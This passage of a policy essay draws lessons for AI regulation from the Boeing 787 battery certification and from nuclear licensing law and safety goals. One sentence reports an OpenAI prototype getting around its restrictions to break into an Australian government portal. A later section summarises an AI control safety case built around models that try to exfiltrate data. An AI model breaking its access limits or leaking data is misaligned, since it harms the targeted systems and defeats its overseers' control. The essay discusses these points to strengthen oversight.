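Thales and Boeing reviewed the results. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf and the agency's own engineers then reviewed Boeing's safety assessment. According to the NTSB, none of them noticed that the assessment relied on an unproven assumption about short circuits. The FAA had approved the test plan in January 2007, three months before it published the proposed conditions. Boeing and the agency had been discussing the requirements for more than two years by then, so they could anticipate much of the text. But the conditions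 that the pilots saw did not specify the tests.

The companies also had two warnings. In the same month as the nail test, a prototype battery went into thermal runaway while charging and started a fire at Securaplane, the company that made the charger. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the electrical system. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit both times. The companies improved the protection against faulty charging in response. The FAA knew about both events. Neither event showed that runaway would spread in the final battery, but both were good reasons to repeat the nail test under harsher conditions.

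### The predicted failure rate and the actual one

Boeing predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries failed before the world's 787s had flown 52,000 hours in service. On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston after the passengers had left, and a mechanic saw flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. On January 16, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu.

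At Boeing's predicted rate, the expected number of failures in 52,000 hours is

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

At Boeing's predicted rate, the chance of two or more failures was about one in 74,000, assuming failures occur independently. The observed rate was one failure per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the prediction. With only two failures, this estimate is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one failure per 7,200 hours to one per 215,000. Even the lowest of these rates is more than 40 times Boeing's prediction. Both aircraft operated from Tokyo, where winter temperatures fall below freezing, and investigators thought the cold might have contributed. The rate may have been lower in warmer places.

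Boeing based its prediction on about 14,000 cells of a similar design that GS Yuasa had sold for industrial use, none of which had failed. If, for example, every cell had run continuously for two years, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that an eight-cell battery operated under the same conditions would fail less than about once in 10 million hours.

The last assumption was the weak one. The NTSB accepted the statistical method as normal industry practice, but found no documented analysis of whether an aircraft would put the same stress on the cells as industrial use. Industrial cells, for example, do not go through repeated changes of altitude. AI developers would face the same objection if they used a model's clean record in customer service to predict how often it would fail while controlling a computer network.

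### Why the tests missed the failure

After the incidents, investigators in both countries repeated the nail test. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB, 2014) found that the short circuit led to thermal runaway only when the ground wire, which connects the battery to the rest of the aircraft, was attached. GS Yuasa had run the test without the wire in 2006.

The NTSB varied the temperature too, up to 70 °C, the highest at which Boeing allowed the battery to operate. Its report also covers the Japanese tests:

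| Test | Temperature | Ground wire | Did runaway spread to other cells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | Typical of a flight, about 10–15 °C | No | No |
| JTSB | 30 °C | No | No |
| JTSB | 30 °C | Yes | Yes |
| JTSB | 70 °C | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB | 11–14 °C | Yes | No |
| NTSB | 70 °C | No | Yes |

GS Yuasa had used the mildest combination, a cool battery without a ground wire. Each row is a single test, so chance may explain some of the differences. The failure in Boston spread even though that part of the aircraft is normally well below 30 °C, so one good result at a low temperature was not reassuring.

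The test results also depended on how engineers caused the short circuit. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) describes tests on single cells using a nail, a blunt indentation and a hot pad. The highest temperature at the same point on the cell ranged from about 240 °C to 375 °C. Engineers could get a better or worse result from the same product by changing the set-up, as evaluators can by changing the harness in an AI evaluation.

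The main problem was how Boeing and the FAA interpreted the conditions, rather than how the conditions were worded. Condition 2 covers thermal runaway from any cause, and condition 6 mentions short circuits in individual cells. But Boeing and FAA officials later testified that they had thought only overcharging could cause the uncontrolled increases described in condition 2, so they saw no need to test whether the battery met that condition after an internal short circuit.

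The permitted temperature was also based on a poor assumption. Boeing took the 70 °C limit from nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft, but the NTSB found that the 787's lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C.

Experts outside aviation could have corrected the central mistake. By 2000, researchers on US Energy Department programmes for car batteries had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could spread to other cells and lead to fire. But the FAA relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to choose the tests.

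In 2008 a committee that included Boeing, Thales, GS Yuasa and the FAA issued DO-311, a standard for rechargeable lithium batteries on aircraft, but it came too late to guide the test plan. The nine conditions were already in force and did not refer to it. The companies redesigned and retested the battery in 2009 and 2010, but DO-311 still did not become one of the 787's certification requirements. Boeing might have missed the failure even if it had applied the standard. The FAA later said that DO-311 needed to be revised to include a test that puts one cell into runaway, and the NTSB noted that it did not cover every aspect of how a battery is installed.

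### The grounding and the redesign

The FAA grounded American 787s on January 16, the day of the emergency landing. Only one US airline had any, a fleet of six, but authorities in Japan and elsewhere also stopped their airlines from flying the aircraft. On April 19 the FAA approved a redesign with three layers of protection:

- Electrical insulation around each cell, better drainage and a narrower voltage range make it less likely that a cell will fail.
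- More insulation between the cells makes it less likely that a failure will spread.
- A sealed steel enclosure and a titanium duct carry heat and gases out of the aircraft if the whole battery fails.

An order requiring these changes took effect on April 26, 100 days after the grounding. Investigators had not found the cause of the short circuit by then, and the NTSB still could not identify it when it finished its report in November 2014.

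It was still reasonable to let the 787 fly again. The enclosure should protect the aircraft whatever causes a battery to fail, so the FAA no longer had to rely on a prediction that failures would be extremely rare. The nine conditions had not required an enclosure, but the FAA was able to require one without first rewriting them. It issued an airworthiness directive, which is an order that corrects an unsafe condition in an existing aircraft design. The duct also met the pilots' 2007 request to keep battery gases out of the cabin.

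AI developers can similarly limit the damage a model could do, for example by restricting which computers it can reach. But unlike a battery, a model can find a way around its restrictions, as the OpenAI prototype that broke into an Australian government portal did.

### What the NTSB wanted to change

In March 2014 a joint team from the FAA and Boeing concluded that the 787 "was soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. In November the NTSB was much more critical, blaming the Boston fire on Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and on the FAA's failure to notice. The NTSB's account is more convincing because the joint team was judging its own organisations' work, and because the battery had failed in a way that neither Boeing nor the FAA had expected.

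The NTSB made several recommendations that would apply to other new technology:

- Manufacturers should state and justify the main assumptions in a safety assessment, and allow a larger margin where they have little data.
- The FAA should be able to trace each special condition to the evidence that the design meets it.
- Lithium battery tests should reproduce the installation on the aircraft and the conditions that lead to the worst result.
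- A panel of independent experts should advise on tests for new technology as early as possible.

Following the second recommendation would probably have exposed the gap in the 787's tests. A list of the evidence for condition 2 would have included only one item on short circuits, a nail test on a prototype. The expert panel addresses a harder problem, since even a complete list helps little if all its readers share the same wrong belief.

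In August 2014 the FAA replied that it was working on a revision of DO-311, checking batteries it had already approved and considering how to set up the panel. The NTSB rated this response acceptable but left the recommendations open.

The FAA kept using special conditions for batteries. In 2017, for example, it issued a set for non-rechargeable lithium batteries on the 787-9, a later version of the aircraft (FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017)). The NTSB found that lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 777, Boeing 737 and Airbus A380 had to meet the same conditions as the 787's, but that the FAA agreed on the tests separately with each applicant. A company could therefore face easier or harder tests than a competitor under the same conditions.

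### Evaluation by the manufacturer's own employees

American law lets the FAA delegate inspections and tests to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's employees. Boeing's authorised representatives can decide on the FAA's behalf that certain tests or reports meet the rules, but only the FAA can certify the aircraft. The NTSB considers some reliance on manufacturers' expertise necessary. The FAA's own engineers also reviewed the safety assessment for the 787 battery and missed the same fault, so delegation does not fully explain the battery's failure.

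Delegation was a more serious problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had left much of the evaluation of MCAS to Boeing employees, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made the software during development. The employees were supposed to act for the public, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing's employees can still evaluate its aircraft under the law, but the FAA now has to approve each employee who acts for it, and managers face penalties for interfering with their work. The law also bars the agency from delegating certain safety decisions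 until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

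## How a regulator can set a first standard and revise it

The United States made the operation of civilian nuclear reactors depend on a safety finding long before it had numerical safety goals. Since 1954 a company has needed a federal licence to operate a civilian reactor, and the regulator may grant one only if it finds that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define the phrase. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) applied it until Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974, and the NRC adopted its first numerical safety goals, on a trial basis, in 1983. Courts let both agencies license reactors before those goals existed.

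### What courts ask of a vague safety test

If Congress gave an AI regulator a similar phrase, developers would probably challenge it in court. Judges would ask whether the law contains a guiding principle, whether the regulator gave reasons for its decision, and whether the developer had fair notice of what the law required.

Almost any safety law contains enough of a guiding principle. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since the 1930s. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a law under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects whatever is "sufficient" to subsidise phone and internet service. A law requiring adequate protection against named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, would probably be upheld too.

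Courts are stricter about an agency's reasons, and can overturn a decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or treated similar companies differently without explaining why. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from this kind of review, which made it easier for the Commerce Department to restrict Claude Fable 5 without giving Anthropic specific details. Congress could avoid the same problem by leaving that exemption out of any AI law.

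Fair notice matters most when an agency punishes a company. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency findings against two television networks because the agency had not warned them that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity could break its rules. Refusing to license a product is less of a problem, since the applicant can read the reasons and apply again. An AI regulator working under a vague law could therefore refuse or delay a release from the start, but should publish its interpretation of the law before it fines anyone.

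### Three court rulings on "adequate protection"

In 1956 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) let a company start building an experimental reactor about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit, although its own expert committee had been noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe. Three labour unions argued that the AEC had to make a full finding of safety before construction. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). It held that the AEC could first make a provisional finding that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site, and leave the definitive finding until the company applied to operate it. The Court thought this sensible because reactor technology was changing fast. The company would also have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

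The company was building at its own risk, because the AEC could not consider the money already spent when it decided whether to grant an operating licence. In dissent, Justice William Douglas doubted that officials could ignore that money. Once a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a "white elephant". The reactor later got its licence, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted, although no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped.

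AI developers also spend most of the money before anyone evaluates the finished model. A regulator could copy the AEC's two steps by reviewing a developer's safety plan before a large training run and the model before release. It could also widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Douglas's objection would still apply, and a provisional approval could make it harder for the regulator to refuse later.

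The next case concerned which dangers a regulator may leave out. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected to two reactors planned about 25 miles south of the city because Cuba might bomb them. The AEC refused to consider enemy attacks. It argued that civilian companies could not design reactors to withstand every modern weapon, that defence was the military's job, and that public hearings were the wrong place to discuss secrets. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this policy in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), calling the law "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency.

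The *Siegel* ruling would help an AI regulator less than it helped the AEC. Deliberate misuse is the main reason to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so a regulator that excluded hostile acts would have little left to evaluate. Courts might also give an AI regulator less freedom, because the judges in *Siegel* considered the nuclear law unusual.

The last case was about a 1985 NRC rule on "backfitting", which means ordering changes to reactors that already have a licence. The rule seemed to let the agency weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) and divided the NRC's powers into two levels. The agency must require adequate protection regardless of cost, although this does not mean zero risk. It may then require further improvements,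 and can weigh their costs against their benefits. The court also called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness". The NRC says it issued a clearer version in 1988, which survived another challenge.

This ruling could change how an AI regulator weighs its two possible errors. Under the formula *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), a larger benefit *B* makes the regulator more willing to release a model. But the D.C. Circuit agreed with an earlier licensing decision that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". If judges read an AI law the same way, officials could not count a model's usefulness when they set the minimum level of protection. Congress can prevent a dispute by stating in the law whether benefits count.

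### How far recent Supreme Court rulings change the answer

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, rather than defer to an agency's interpretation just because the law is ambiguous. The ruling would have made little difference in 1987, even though it sounds like a serious problem for a regulator with a vague test, because the D.C. Circuit did not defer to the NRC on costs either.

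*Loper Bright* also recognises that Congress can deliberately leave a decision to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. "Adequate" is a similar word, so a court would probably leave the regulator to judge whether a particular filter is good enough, but would itself decide which dangers an AI law covers and whether costs matter. An agency's interpretation can still persuade judges if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and kept to it, so an AI regulator has a legal reason to publish its approach early.

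The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. A new statute that expressly lets a regulator hold back a dangerous model would meet this requirement much more easily than an old export law that does not mention AI models.

### How "adequate protection" acquired a number

At first the AEC could not have set a meaningful limit on accident risk, because nobody knew how to calculate it. Instead, the agency imagined severe accidents and required designs that would contain them. A government study produced the first method for calculating the risk in 1975, according to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the following year the NRC's expert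 advisory committee proposed a first set of safety goals.

The NRC tried a revised set of goals for two years from 1983. During the trial, staff could not use the goals to license a reactor, and nobody could argue about them in licensing hearings. Staff compared the goals with several earlier decisions. The results were generally consistent but depended on how staff treated uncertainty and other considerations.

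The final goals of 1986 begin with words: living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to a person's life or health. The NRC then turned this into a number. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If the background risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit is

0.001 × 5 / 10,000 = 5 / 10,000,000,

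or one death a year for every two million people exposed to that risk. A second goal applied the same 0.1% to cancer deaths, among people within ten miles. The trial version had used 50 miles, but most of the radiation would fall much closer to the plant.

The NRC chose the 0.1% figure, which could not be derived from science, because at that level people who lived near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It acknowledged that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. An AI regulator could choose a similar fraction of an existing risk, such as the yearly losses from cyberattacks, but it would have to defend the choice as a value judgement.

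To check the risk of death directly, engineers have to estimate how often the core overheats, whether the containment building fails, where the radiation goes and how many people it kills. The first estimate is the easiest. The NRC therefore also used core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the core. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than one in 10,000. Its advisers suggested that the containment should fail in no more than a tenth of those accidents, which gives

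1 / 10,000 × 1 / 10 = 1 / 100,000.

If such a failure killed a particular neighbour at most one time in 20, that person's risk would stay within the limit of 5 in 10 million.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a similar method for AI. Companies would start from an acceptable level of harm, use it to set limits on what a model can do, and rely mainly on those limits when they decide about release. Evaluators can measure capabilities more easily than expected deaths, but nobody can yet convert a score on a hacking test into a number of victims, whereas reactor engineers understand how core damage leads to a release of radiation. The nuclear goals also left out sabotage, because the NRC had no basis for measuring that risk. AI regulators would have to deal with deliberate attacks from the start.

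The NRC never used the goals as pass marks for individual reactors. In 1990 it decided that its risk estimates were too uncertain for that, and that it would keep judging adequate protection plant by plant. Officials used the goals to check whether the rules as a whole were strict enough. The NRC notes that the policy, though not a regulation, influenced later decisions, including those on backfitting.

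The NRC also had to abandon one number. In 1986 it proposed that a "large release" of radiation should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it didn't define "large". Staff tried several definitions and concluded in 1993 that any of them would make the limit thousands of times stricter than the health goals, or nearly so. The NRC then stopped looking for a definition. If the limit had been binding, it could have kept safe reactors from operating.

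### Starting with an evaluator's findings

A regulator does not need a threshold if it requires an outside evaluation and an answer to every serious finding. It does need the power to reject a bad answer, since a developer could otherwise respond to evidence of a dangerous ability with a promise to study it. The rule could accept three kinds of answer:

- The developer fixes the fault, and the model passes a new test.
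- The developer removes or restricts the function.
- The developer gives evidence that the finding is wrong.

The new test should include tasks that the developer has not seen, unlike SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra, which repeated the same task.

This approach favours developers with weak evaluators, because developers don't have to answer a report without findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The regulator should therefore require evaluators to report how long they worked, which harness they used and what they tried. It could then send a model back for more testing if the evaluator found nothing because it tested too little.

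### Comparing a new model with one already on sale

A regulator could also begin by requiring a new model to be no more dangerous than an existing one. The nuclear advisers proposed a similar limit in 1980, according to the NRC. They cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the same output, they said, nuclear power should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two.

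For AI, an evaluator would give both models the same tasks with equally strong harnesses. Officials would not have to agree on an acceptable level of risk, and some faults in the test would affect both models equally. Anthropic used this kind of comparison to defend Fable 5.

Comparing a new model with an older one only helps if the older one is safe enough. If each new model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the one before, ten releases could raise the risk by 63%. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every model with the same reference. A model with an entirely new ability is harder to assess because there may be nothing to compare it with.

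Detecting small differences also requires large tests. Suppose the old model helps with 2% of dangerous requests and the new one with 3%, a 50% increase. If an evaluator gives each model 1,000 requests, a conventional statistical test will detect the difference only about 30% of the time. A regulator that allowed release whenever the test found no significant difference would usually clear the worse model. It should instead require the developer to show that any increase is below a stated limit.

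This option suits routine updates best, because the two models have similar abilities and the evaluator can reuse most of the test.

### A provisional number and the trials it takes

If a regulator can count failures, it can set a provisional limit and add a safety margin. Suppose it wants a model's safeguards to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests in real use. It suspects that criminals are better than testers at bypassing the safeguards, so it divides the limit by ten and requires a failure rate below one in 10,000 in testing.

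Even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 / *n*.

To show a rate below one in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A rule that tolerates one failure needs more:

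| Failure rate the developer must rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Software can send a model 30,000 requests fairly cheaply, but the trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might write 300 requests and reword each one 100 times. If a model that refuses one version nearly always refuses the others, the 30,000 trials provide little more evidence than 300 would, and they rule out only a failure rate above one in 100.

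Attackers can also keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Counting a skilled team's whole attack, carried out over days, as one trial would be more realistic, but nobody can pay for 30,000 of those trials.

Reactors pose the same difficulty. A hundred reactors would have to run for 300 years without severe core damage to show that the rate is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often pumps, valves and other parts fail. Provisional numbers therefore work best for faults that evaluators can test often and cheaply, such as a filter's response to ordinary dangerous requests, while for rare disasters the regulator has to rely on an argument that the risk is low.

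With a single cutoff, a small difference in risk can also decide whether a model is released or refused. The nuclear advisers' 1980 proposal avoided this by giving most risks both an upper limit and a lower goal. An AI regulator could clear models that do better than the goal, block those that exceed the limit, and examine the rest more closely. Officials would still have to keep the numbers up to date. China rewrote its tests in 2025 but kept its 90% pass mark.

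### Safety cases and reviewers who disagree

A safety case can cover dangers that are too rare to count. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) describe what one might look like for an AI agent that works inside its developer's company and could leak sensitive information. Testers build models that try to steal data in a simulation of the agent's workplace. The developer then has to argue that the testers drew out those models' full ability to steal data, that its controls will work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the chance of a leak is cautious.

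The reviewer's hardest job is often to judge whether safeguards fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same model to recognise a dangerous request, one attack in ten may defeat them together. A reviewer who only reads the developer's argument could miss such a link, so the regulator needs specialists who can run their own tests. At least some of them should come from outside the industry, because a regulator can share a developer's mistaken assumption, which is how Boeing and the FAA came to approve the 787's battery.

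Safety cases also depend on who reads them. A regulator can measure this by giving the same files to two evaluators who do not see each other's decisions. Suppose they judge 100 files as follows:

| | Second evaluator accepts | Second evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First evaluator rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 files, which looks good. But each accepts 80% of the files, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. The chance that both would accept a file is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both would reject it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 0.68 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far the evaluators improve on this:

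kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 if two evaluators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. A value of 0.375 means they achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance. With only 100 files, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.13 to 0.62.

The disagreement would matter to developers. Both evaluators rejected ten files, and each rejected ten more that the other passed. With only one evaluator, 80 files would pass. If developers could try both and use the better verdict, 90 would pass. If they needed both to approve, only 70 would.

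Regulators should publish the whole table along with kappa, because kappa depends on how common rejections are. If both evaluators had accepted 40 files, rejected 40, and disagreed on the other 20, they would still have agreed on 80 files, but kappa would have been 0.6. Kappa measures consistency rather than accuracy, since two evaluators can share a wrong belief. To check accuracy, the regulator could secretly include some files with known faults.

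### When to revise a standard

A first standard should set a date for its review. The NRC's two-year trial suited reactors, which run for decades. At the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra releases, two years would cover almost ten models from one company, so reviewing the standard every six months makes more sense for AI. The old standard should stay in force until officials replace it, because if it expired automatically, a late review would have the same effect as the American AI Security Act's release by default.

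Some events should start a review sooner:

- A released model causes a serious incident that the evaluation should have predicted.
- The leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.
- A new harness raises a model's score by more than a set amount.
- Two evaluators reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The regulator should define these triggers in advance, so that officials cannot reopen the standard merely to help or hurt one company. A trigger should lead to a review, not an automatic change, because the cause may be unclear. For example, if every model refuses every question in a test, the models may all be safe or may all have learned the questions. The regulator can find out which by testing them on new, secret questions.

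Officials may also need to act before the review ends. The NRC can do this while keeping its rules stable. It presumes that a reactor that complies with the rules is safe enough, but it can demand more if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, according to a 1997 memorandum quoted in the NRC history.

Before making a numerical limit binding, the regulator can apply it to earlier decisions, as the NRC did during its trial. If the proposed limit would have blocked every model now on sale, either it is too strict or officials have been clearing dangerous models. The regulator should find out which is true before enforcing the limit.

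It would also help if the regulator published each decision with the model version, the test procedure, the findings, the developer's answers and its own reasons, though it could withhold details that would help an attacker. China does not publish refusals or waiting times. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether officials treat companies alike, and would show later applicants what to expect.

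A second body should repeat some evaluations, because a published report may look careful and still be wrong. The regulator could choose one evaluation in ten at random, plus those for any release with unusually high stakes. If it chose only suspicious evaluations, it would not learn how often ordinary ones are wrong.

### Models already on the market

When a standard becomes stricter, the regulator has to decide whether older models must meet it. A 1970 rule let the US Atomic Energy Commission order a change to a licensed reactor if the change would provide "substantial, additional protection". The commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the rule had not made officials systematically consider improvements to older plants. But the head of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force complained that the changes officials did order had cost consumers billions of dollars.

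The two levels in the 1987 ruling would be a better guide for AI. If new evidence shows that a model lacks the minimum protection, the developer should have to fix or withdraw it whatever the cost. For a smaller improvement, officials could weigh the benefit against the cost and give the developer time, much as the FDA gave drug companies deadlines to find better evidence. Regulators would then not need an exemption like the EU's for older high-risk systems.

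Software is often easier to update than a reactor. Anthropic trained and installed a new classifier for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Open-weight models are harder to update after release, so the regulator should require a larger safety margin before a developer publishes the weights.

### Gathering evidence first or setting binding limits now

In a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues favour gathering evidence first so that early rules do not lock in bad policies, an approach they call "trust but verify". They regard California's SB 53 as a first step, and expect the state to need better evaluators and more information about serious incidents.

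ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a robust requirement for outside checks, California may be able to enforce SB 53 only against fairly egregious violations. ARI quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the "trust but verify" approach, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report cited tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the available evidence. The original argument for gathering evidence therefore included outside verification, which a law that only requires disclosure would leave out.

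After working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group joined Anthropic and one of its advisers joined OpenAI. This is a weak reason to discount the report's argument, but developers would benefit if binding limits were delayed.

The nuclear history supports Singer and colleagues' position on numbers. A limit set in 1954 would have been a guess, and the NRC's unusable definition of a large release shows that experts could still get a number badly wrong in 1986. Trying the goals for two years without legal force let officials find problems while mistakes did little harm.

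The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required licences for reactors before it had numerical limits on their risk. Companies had to submit evidence about their reactors, and the agency could refuse permission while it was still learning how to measure the risk. A government can do the same with AI. It can immediately require developers to undergo outside evaluation and respond to the findings, while it tries out numerical limits without yet using them to decide any release.

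The harder choice is whether to let officials block a model during this period. If they can't, developers may release a model even when an evaluator has found a serious danger, and the harm may be irreversible. If officials can block any model they consider unsafe, they may hold back useful products or favour some companies, as critics suspected in the Fable 5 case. A narrow power would reduce both risks. Officials could hold a model only if they identify a specific danger in writing, explain what evidence or change would lift the hold, and let a court review the decision quickly. They would still make mistakes, but a developer with the right evidence could get a wrongful block lifted within weeks.
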